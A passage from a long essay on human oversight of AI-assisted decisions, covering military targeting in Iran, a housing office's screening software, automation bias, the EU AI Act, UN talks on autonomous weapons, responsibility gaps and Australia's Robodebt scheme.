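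Accounts also differ on what the attackers believed. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States acted on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site. The officials emphasise the old classification, though both could be true. The mission thinks the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and were reckless about it, while President Trump has said nobody attacked the school on purpose. The Pentagon's report might settle some of this, but Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg story that officials would withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

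If the officials are right that the database was wrong, spending longer on it would not have saved the school, but checking a recent satellite image might have. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target with a recent image, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. Buildings don't move, so analysts could have done this in the weeks before the war without delaying any strike.

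The law does not leave this entirely to a commander's calculations. Human Rights Watch explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. A check that takes ten minutes and can be done weeks ahead is hard to call infeasible. Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already found some anomalies.

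### When waiting kills

Commanders often have good reason to hurry. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. According to an Army report described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, Iran responded with the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. Defenders intercepted most of the strikes, but a drone that nobody detected killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Quicker approval would not have saved them, but a day's review would have been far too slow for the attacks that defenders did detect.

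Emergency braking is the clearest case for speed. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres each second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 21 metres before she brakes. An automatic brake is meant to avoid that delay, so requiring her approval would defeat its purpose. Braking for a shadow may cause a rear-end collision, but that is usually much less serious than hitting a pedestrian.

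In air defence, acting on a false alarm can be as deadly as waiting. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had good reason to fear delay, since a real missile would have killed them.

Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground, where soldiers have to work out what people intend. In 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once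 that the decision and the responsibility were his. His story is a better argument for human responsibility than for human accuracy, and he accepts that an AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

### Three ways to make time for judgement

People can set limits in advance. Automated air defences already fire without approval for each shot, but only under conditions people have chosen. For example, a base might let its system intercept anything approaching above a certain speed, unless it is in a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. Officers can spend a month debating those conditions and stand by them afterwards. Limits set in advance suit dangers that people can foresee and sensors can tell apart. They work badly when the facts behind them go out of date. A rule that permitted strikes on Revolutionary Guard facilities would have permitted the strike on Minab, because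 the records still listed the school as one. A better rule would also exclude any target without a recent image.

Another remedy is to delay only irreversible acts. Software could redirect a surveillance drone at once, while a strike on a building would wait until a person had studied the target. This puts the delay where it is most useful, but there may be no time for it if an enemy is about to fire. Small reversible steps can also make the final, irreversible one hard to refuse. By the time a commander sees the target, aircraft may be in the air and everyone may expect approval. Some acts also only look reversible, such as sending a homeless woman a refusal letter that discourages her from applying again.

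The third remedy, reviewing selected cases, suits the housing office best. Working alone, its software grants 5,600 applications and refuses 4,400. The 600 wrong refusals account for 60,000 of the 64,000 lost nights. If staff review only the refusals, as accurately as before, they still reverse 300 wrong ones and wrongly grant 20 rooms. Lost nights fall to 34,400. This is fewer than under full review, because staff no longer take rooms from 40 people whom the software had rightly housed, and it takes less than half the work. Nobody waits longer for a room than under the software alone, since the people it accepts move in at once.

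Selection goes wrong when the software picks the cases. If staff receive only the files it rates with low confidence, they never see the mistakes it rates with high confidence. The label on the school in Minab was settled, so this kind of selection could have missed it. An office can guard against this by adding a random sample of the remaining cases. A military planner can also select by what is at stake, and send every target near homes or schools to a person, whatever the software's confidence level.

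Of the three, only limits set in advance are fast enough for brakes and air defence. There is time for all three when the decision concerns a fixed building.

### How rivals hurry each other

A state that would like to check its targets carefully may fear that a rival won't. Suppose each of two states can be careful or quick, and that these invented scores show how well one of them does:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is quick |
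|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Quick | 4 | 2 |

The state scores one point more by being quick, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both are quick and each scores 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes. The commentary in War on the Rocks accepts that Western armies must keep pace with their adversaries, but argues that restraint holds alliances together and keeps the public's support. If a quick state loses two points because wrongful strikes drive away allies and public support, its scores fall to 2 and 0, and it does better by being careful whatever its rival does. A government that can keep its investigations secret loses fewer points. Neither table includes civilian deaths.

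An agreement to slow down would be hard to enforce. Each side can count the other's missile silos by satellite but can't see how long an officer spent on a file, so it may assume the worst. This is one difficulty for the international talks on autonomous weapons.

Armies can create the same pressure internally. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes targeting software that sets high quotas and awards units points that earn them more weapons. Hehir, who wants binding limits on such systems, notes that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war. The law requires armies to weigh the expected harm to civilians one strike at a time, so a thousand strikes could each be lawful even if nobody had considered the total harm.

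Civilian organisations also compete on speed. A lender that answers in a minute will take customers from one that answers in a day. A regulator can relieve that pressure by requiring every lender to do the same check, but no regulator has that power over states at war. A state can still check its fixed targets in peacetime, when taking an extra week gives a rival no advantage.

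## What human control must include to be worth having

An analyst with ten minutes to check a target still doesn't control the strike if she can't reject the target or can't tell when she should. Laws and policies often require a person to oversee an AI system without saying why. The purpose might be to prevent harm, or to have a person decide because that matters in itself, and a design that serves one purpose can fail the other.

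### Two reasons to keep a person in charge

If the purpose of human control is to prevent harm, it is worth exactly as much as the harm it prevents. But if it matters in itself that a person makes the decision, as Susienka thinks it does when a hospital refuses a patient treatment, human control can be worth having even when it doesn't improve outcomes.

As long as reviewers improve the results, both reasons support keeping them. But suppose the housing office's software becomes so accurate that its reviewers do more harm than good. In a year they accept 30 people whom the software wrongly refused, but they also refuse 60 people whom it had rightly accepted. If each person wrongly refused spends 100 nights outside, the review adds a net 3,000 nights outside.

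An office that only wants to prevent harm should then stop reviewing individual cases. Its staff would still set the rule, watch the results, hear appeals and switch the software off if it went wrong. An office that thinks a person should decide each case would keep the caseworker and try to improve her decisions, perhaps by having her consult a colleague before she overrules the software. But it can't take away her power to overrule, because her approval means something only if she could have withheld it. Anyone with that power will sometimes use it wrongly.

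The applicants pay for those mistakes, which is harder to justify for a housing decision than for a criminal sentence.

### Meaningful human control

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. Within a year, the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It still has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised the idea as subjective and ambiguous.

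The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account in 2018. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that can recognise and respond to reasons, and if that way of deciding is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to machines and the people around them, and arrived at two conditions:

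- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may fairly hold her to account for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An automatic brake can meet both, because it stops for pedestrians, as the driver would want, and its engineers know what it does and know that they are responsible for it.

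A caseworker who approves every recommendation may meet neither condition. In the tenancy example, everyone in the office would agree that a woman who has left a violent partner needs a room, but this doesn't affect the result, because the caseworker sees only the words "has accommodation". The office therefore fails the tracking condition, and it may fail the tracing condition too, even though a dozen people were involved. The supplier's engineer understands the software but has never thought about such tenancies, and the caseworker, who has met many women in this position, doesn't know how the software treats them.

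The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. If managers want to save money and caseworkers want to fill every room, the software can't fully respond to both. Somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, much as somebody had to decide whether the ventilator software should count lives or years of life.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They think this requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If the housing office never finds out where refused applicants slept, it is deciding and intervening without sensing, so it won't know when to change course.

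### What the overseer needs

Sarah Sterz and her co-authors (2024) focused on the human overseer. They set four conditions for effective oversight, each of which can go unmet in an ordinary office.

| What an effective overseer has | How the caseworker might lack it | What the office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change what the system does or the effects it has | Her rejections go into a queue that nobody reads | Make her decision take effect at once |
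| Enough knowledge of the system and the case | She sees a score but not the file | Show her the file and the facts that decided it |
| Control over her own actions | She is exhausted and on her fortieth file | Limit the number of files in a day |
| Intentions that fit the role | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes | Stop paying for speed |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions might satisfy someone who wants only to prevent harm, since a well-designed machine can meet them with nobody watching. Someone who thinks a person should make each decision also needs the caseworker to meet Sterz's conditions for every file, because the software still decides the files it doesn't send her.

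### An experiment with a delivery drone

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested what happens when a machine narrows an overseer's options. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Near the end of each video, the drone met a problem such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six actions: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

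A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In each of the first nine situations, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI never removed it. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, explains that the wrong actions left for the groups with two and four options were the ones people had chosen most often in a previous study. In the tenth situation, no action worked. Everyone therefore crashed at least once, and then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

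People with one action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, but having more than two made no significant difference. People with one action also felt they had known less and had less to do with the crash. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The abstract reports the same for the AI, but the results section reports a difference between people with one action and people with six.

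The group with one action was also the only one to choose significantly more accurately than the others. A further analysis in the 2024 report hints that removing wrong options helped at first. Early in the experiment, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but by the ninth situation the gap had almost disappeared.

The experiment's design gave the group with one action its advantage. Because the AI never removed the right action, these participants could fail only by rejecting the action they were given or running out of time. If the AI had sometimes removed the right action, they could not have saved the drone in those cases, while someone with all six actions might have.

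People rated how responsible they felt for a crash that they could not have prevented, and those with six available actions felt more responsible than those with one. A designer could therefore make overseers feel more responsible by giving them options that don't help. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and agree with Sterz's team that oversight based on them should not satisfy the law.

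Rejecting every action was probably a pseudo-choice too, since it could not save the drone. People did it less than 2 per cent of the time, whichever figures are used, though the paper's counts are inconsistent. Its discussion gives 44 rejections in 2,800 decisions, but the figures for the four groups (22, 11, 6 and 11) add up to 50, and 274 people making ten decisions each would make 2,740.

The participants were not drone pilots, and nobody could get hurt, but the experiment shows how the two reasons for human control can conflict. If the only goal is fewer crashes, an AI this good should choose the action, and Faas and colleagues themselves ask whether human oversight should be required in such a case. Keeping a person responsible means giving her a real choice and accepting that she will sometimes crash the drone. In the 2024 report, people given one action also found the work less meaningful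 than people given two or six. The difference grew over the ten situations, so it could matter in a job that someone does for years.

### Why overseers miss mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a caseworker overlooks a missing page because the software accepted the form. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice despite good evidence that it is wrong, as when a caseworker confirms the software's conclusion that a woman has a safe home even though a police report in the file contradicts it.

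Caseworkers who miss the software's mistakes are not simply lazy. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time, a caseworker who checks every file carefully will find nothing wrong in 49 out of 50, and have less and less reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

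Recent experiments give little reason to think people have become better at this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors trained in using AI six written cases, with diagnostic suggestions from a language model. Half the doctors received correct suggestions throughout and scored 85 per cent on average. The other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73 per cent. The gap shows that the doctors often failed to make up for the errors, though not how much worse the bad advice was than no advice, because no group worked without AI.

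Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 participants screen job applicants, some with AI and some without. Those who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time in some conditions. If an employer relied on such reviewers to catch an AI's discrimination, they would mostly approve it.

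Overseers do not always defer, however, as the judges in Dane County showed. Human control should be judged by whether people depart from the machine's recommendations in the right cases. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a caseworker who approves 99 per cent of recommendations may have excellent software or may not be reading the files.

The office could test its reviewers by mixing 50 invented files with known errors into a month's work and counting how many each reviewer catches. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to the X-rays that luggage screeners check. If a reviewer catches only ten of the 50, her approval of a real file is little reassurance.

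### When an oversight rule becomes an excuse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in a 2022 paper. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He also thought the policies do harm, because they let a government adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer objections by pointing to the person who is supposed to oversee it, who can then end up with the blame.

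Green does not want algorithms to run unsupervised. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require the agency to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) offer a partial reply. They point out that a person in an automated process can correct errors, but can also explain the decision, protect someone's dignity, or slow things down so that others can object. They want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs the person is there to do. On this view, a caseworker who rarely catches a mistake may still be worth having because she can tell a man why the office refused him. Another reply is that most of the failures Green describes come from bad arrangements. Someone who has 20 seconds and no file will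 miss errors, but this doesn't show how she would do with ten minutes and the file.

Both replies are fair, but the evidence Green asks for is still needed. If an office defended risky software by promising that its staff would catch the mistakes, it can't now defend it by saying that the staff are good at explaining refusals. And if the office believes that better arrangements would help, it can test them by planting the 50 files.

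### What Article 14 demands, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
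- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

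Together, the two articles cover most of what Sterz and her co-authors say an overseer needs to know and be able to do. They do much less about incentives, such as those of a caseworker whose bonus depends on speed. The requirement to "remain aware" of automation bias may achieve little if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent that bias.

Much will depend on how regulators test for compliance. Markus Langer and colleagues (2025) note that a checklist is simple but may lead regulators to approve oversight that doesn't work, while testing real overseers takes time and money and has to be adapted to each setting. An office could tick every item above with a good manual, a training course and a stop button, and still have reviewers who miss four out of five mistakes.

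None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force that July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing benefit claims or job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

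The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The expert group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

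Software that only proposes targets, like the systems used in Gaza and Iran, doesn't fit that description because a person approves the strike. *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* (Jaura, 2026) points out that the distinction becomes less clear when an operator has only a few seconds to approve each of hundreds of recommendations.

The expert group adopted its non-binding final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it includes restrictions on systems that can't comply. But after Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes, the final version dropped references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability,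 explainability and traceability.

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and has reason to emphasise the deletions, but they would still matter a good deal. The states kept the principle of human control but removed several of the terms that would help people check for it. A commander can't understand the effects of a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict, and without traceability it is hard to find the person who should answer for an attack.

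The states also disagree about what their agreement means. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States wanted flexibility over human judgement. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the meeting that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

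Turkey has a point about constant control, because requiring it would rule out air defences that have to fire before anyone can approve a shot. But people can keep control of such weapons in other ways. A draft discussed that week would have ensured that only a human could change a system's targets and mission, and that people could deactivate it. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep both measures. In a working paper for the talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. Under that rule, a system might fire at a missile or a tank, but not at a house where soldiers are thought to be sleeping.

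The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. About 100 states wanted binding rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which is at war and, like its opponent, relies heavily on drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

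The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. After arguing through the night, the states agreed early on 21 November to spend two more years working out an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

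In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Some observers think these states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no single state could block them. Campaigners against landmines took that route and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined it. The states that make the most advanced autonomous weapons might likewise stay out of a treaty, although it could still make the weapons harder to justify in public.

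Schwarz (2026) thinks, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, that debates like this one focus too much on whether a system complies with the law. She treats responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects and see them as human beings rather than data points. A weapon could comply with every clause of a future treaty even if no one took this kind of responsibility toward the people it kills.

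### Judgement that nobody can write down

If human control is worth having, in itself or for its results, people presumably bring something to a decision that machines lack. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that experienced people notice what matters in a situation, including things they weren't looking for, and that this ability can't be reduced to rules. If it could, they say, programmers would probably have written the rules into the machines already.

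One of Wood and Rebera's examples is the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sun when a soldier could lawfully shoot him. A targeting system may correctly identify him as a lawful target, while a soldier may see him and hesitate. Wood and Rebera claim only that the machine cannot detect what made the soldier stop and think, not that shooting the man would be wrong.

They also think that people can apply this kind of judgement to the machine itself. An animal handler can't read a dog's mind, but after months together she can often tell when it is confused or about to bolt. An operator might similarly learn from experience when an opaque system is close to its limits.

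Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. A commander should therefore use an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making all the decisions that need it, and if more predictable systems or other people can't relieve her. For example, she might let a system intercept incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on whether to order an attack. They think she has handed over too much if she finishes the day with plenty of judgement left.

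The advice to save judgement for the decisions that need it is sensible for a caseworker with forty files as well as for a commander. But finishing the day with no capacity for judgement left seems unwise, since the worst emergency may come in the evening. The advice also depends on tired people noticing how tired they are. Wood and Rebera rely partly on superiors to step in, which helps only if the superiors are less tired.

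Their claim about rules is less convincing. Machine-learning systems learn patterns from examples as well as following written rules, so a system could in principle learn some of what an experienced soldier notices, even if neither could put it into words. Whether it would hesitate at the right moment needs testing. Judgement that nobody can explain is also hard to check, because a prejudice can feel just like an insight to the person who has it. A caseworker who "just knew" that a man was lying may have picked up a real sign, or may have disliked his accent. She should be free to telephone his sister because of that feeling, but not to refuse him a room because of it.

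### Questions that tell control from a formality

An organisation that says a person is in control should be able to answer these questions about her:

1. Is she there to correct mistakes, to make the decision, or to explain it?
2. Does she see the facts of the case, or only the machine's recommendation?
3. Does she know which mistakes the system tends to make?
4. If she says no, what happens next, and can that lead to a better result?
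5. How long does she have for each case, and how many has she already done that day?
6. What does it cost her to disagree with the machine?
7. How many planted mistakes did she catch last month?
8. When she overrules the machine, how often is she right?
9. Who can change the rule or switch the system off, and does she know how to reach them?
10. If her involvement makes the results worse, what reason for keeping her could the organisation give to the people who bear the cost?

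## Who must answer when a machine-assisted decision does harm

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the car made a mistake, but was streaming a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

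### The parts of responsibility

People responsible for a harm may have to explain it, accept blame, pay compensation or prevent a repeat. After the Tempe crash, these burdens fell on different people.

| Part | Who bore it |
|---|---|
| Explaining what happened | Federal investigators, with Uber's help |
| Bearing blame | Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided that Uber was not criminally liable |
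| Paying compensation | Uber, which settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum |
| Preventing a repeat | Uber, which put a second person back in each car and left Volvo's braking on |

The investigators could establish that Uber had switched off the braking, but only someone at Uber could say why that had seemed acceptable. A full explanation includes the decision-makers' reasons, so an outside inquiry can't provide all of it.

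Someone may have to explain a harm, pay for it, or take the blame for it without having to do all three. An employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake even if nobody blames the employer. So even if nobody deserves blame for a harm, someone may still have to explain it or pay for it.

### The dilemma about machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that machines that learn would cause harms for which nobody could justly be held responsible. It started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is therefore responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible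 if the candle explodes.

This arrangement fails when machines learn. Matthias gives the example of a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, at great cost. Nobody in the building told the lift to do that. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but can't predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

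The manufacturer could have predicted more than this suggests. Matthias himself says that a machine that learns by trial and error will make errors. A competent manufacturer would therefore expect the lift to strand somebody eventually, and could program it never to leave a call unanswered for more than five minutes. Leaving out that limit would be an ordinary fault, so the responsibility gap covers only harms that occur even though everyone took reasonable precautions.

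Harms for which nobody is to blame are not new. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and society absorbs the cost. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common. He told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution and that the gap in responsibility had become part of a wider "responsibility crisis".

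His paper mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the argument from control is about blame. It is much weaker when applied to compensation, because the law already makes people pay for some harms they did not control.

### Weapons that nobody can be punished for

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned that it might choose targets nobody intended. It also seems unfair to blame the commanding officer, who did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

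*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* groups Sparrow with writers concerned mainly with punishment, while *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* reads both him and Matthias as writing about blame. Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that commanders are to blame if they send out autonomous weapons with poor rules of engagement or without adequate precautions, but his argument doesn't cover cases where the commander was careful.

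Sparrow's premise is also too strong if it requires someone to blame for every wrongful death. Soldiers sometimes kill the wrong person through an honest mistake, and this alone doesn't make a war unjust. His argument is more persuasive about atrocities. An army can put a soldier on trial for massacring prisoners, but it may have no one to put on trial if a machine does the same.

### Whether anything is missing

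Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace the harm to a responsible person, there is no gap. If we can't, there is nobody it would be fitting to blame, so it was a mistake to demand a culprit and there is still no gap.

The dispute is partly about what a gap is. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines it as a mismatch between the responsibility we can attribute to people and the amount we strongly intuit that someone should bear. Matthias trusts those intuitions and Tigard doesn't. Tigard is right that a grieving family's wish to blame somebody can't make anyone deserve blame. But this reply doesn't work for compensation. A patient paralysed by a surgical robot needs money for her care, even if every engineer and surgeon did their job well.

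Tigard also suggests that some machines might bear some kinds of responsibility themselves. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Christian List compares AI systems with organisations, which we already hold responsible as groups. The comparison is little practical help to an injured person. A company has money to pay damages, and people can sincerely apologise on its behalf. Today's AI systems own nothing, so someone else would have to pay.

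### Four gaps instead of one

The most useful contribution to this debate divides the problem up. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of these gaps:

- **Culpability.** Nobody can fairly be blamed. A driver, a car manufacturer and several software companies might all contribute to an avoidable crash that none of them could have predicted.
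- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain their own actions to each other, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
- **Public accountability.** Citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because it relies on a private supplier whose work is hard to scrutinise.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

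Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. If a law makes car manufacturers compensate the victims of every crash, engineers may still not discuss what could go wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise reformers who expect a legal or technical fix to be enough.

They don't list a compensation gap, and they treat payment to victims as one of the things blame helps bring about. A European Commission report that Danaher describes lists the gap separately. That seems better, since the person who ought to pay may have done nothing wrong.

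Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that a responsibility gap doesn't require a machine that learns. A large bureaucracy can produce one with very simple software, because each official handles only a small part of the decision.

### Robodebt

The software can be simple, as it was in Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme that Australia's government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. The program compared the income people had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, Centrelink asked the person to explain the difference, often from many years earlier. If they did not reply or no longer had their payslips, the program spread the tax office's total evenly over the period it covered, often a whole year.

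Suppose, using simplified figures, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. A woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$20,800, which averages A$800 a fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only A$150, so the program calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$350 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her A$4,550, although she owes nothing.

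The averaging was unlawful because Australian law based these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. An annual average matches those earnings only if the person's income never varied, and people who move in and out of benefits typically don't have steady incomes all year. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The government needed evidence of a debt before it demanded payment, but in practice people had to prove they owed nothing.

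Staff had used averages before, but usually as part of a manual investigation. Automation removed most of that work, and Centrelink went from about 20,000 of these cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Officials had plenty of warning. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that the plan did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled against averaging in several cases. The government continued the scheme and did not appeal his decisions, though an appeal might have led to a public ruling. Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance at the agency, told her superiors that the scheme was wrong. The government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

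Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It found that officials had concealed the legal problem, and that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding. The commission made 57 recommendations, including that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and open the underlying rules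 to independent experts.

Under a settlement the court approved in 2021, the government refunded what it had collected, dropped the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, without admitting liability. The claimants then reopened the case because of evidence from the Royal Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

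Matthias's argument does not explain any of this, because the program did exactly what officials had designed it to do, and anyone with a calculator could have reproduced its mistakes. Many people could be blamed, and in 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct a total of 97 times. There was a gap in public accountability, because people who received bills could not find out how the agency had calculated them, and a gap in active responsibility, because officials who knew about the problem did not stop it.

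### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Robodebt's frontline staff mostly escaped official blame, but people in similar positions can become what M. C. Elish calls "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. In Elish's comparison, damage to the operator's reputation protects the system and the organisation behind it.

In a 2019 paper she discusses Air France Flight 447, which was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked the tubes that measured its speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings. One of them kept pulling the nose up, the wings lost lift, and the crew did not recognise what was happening. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

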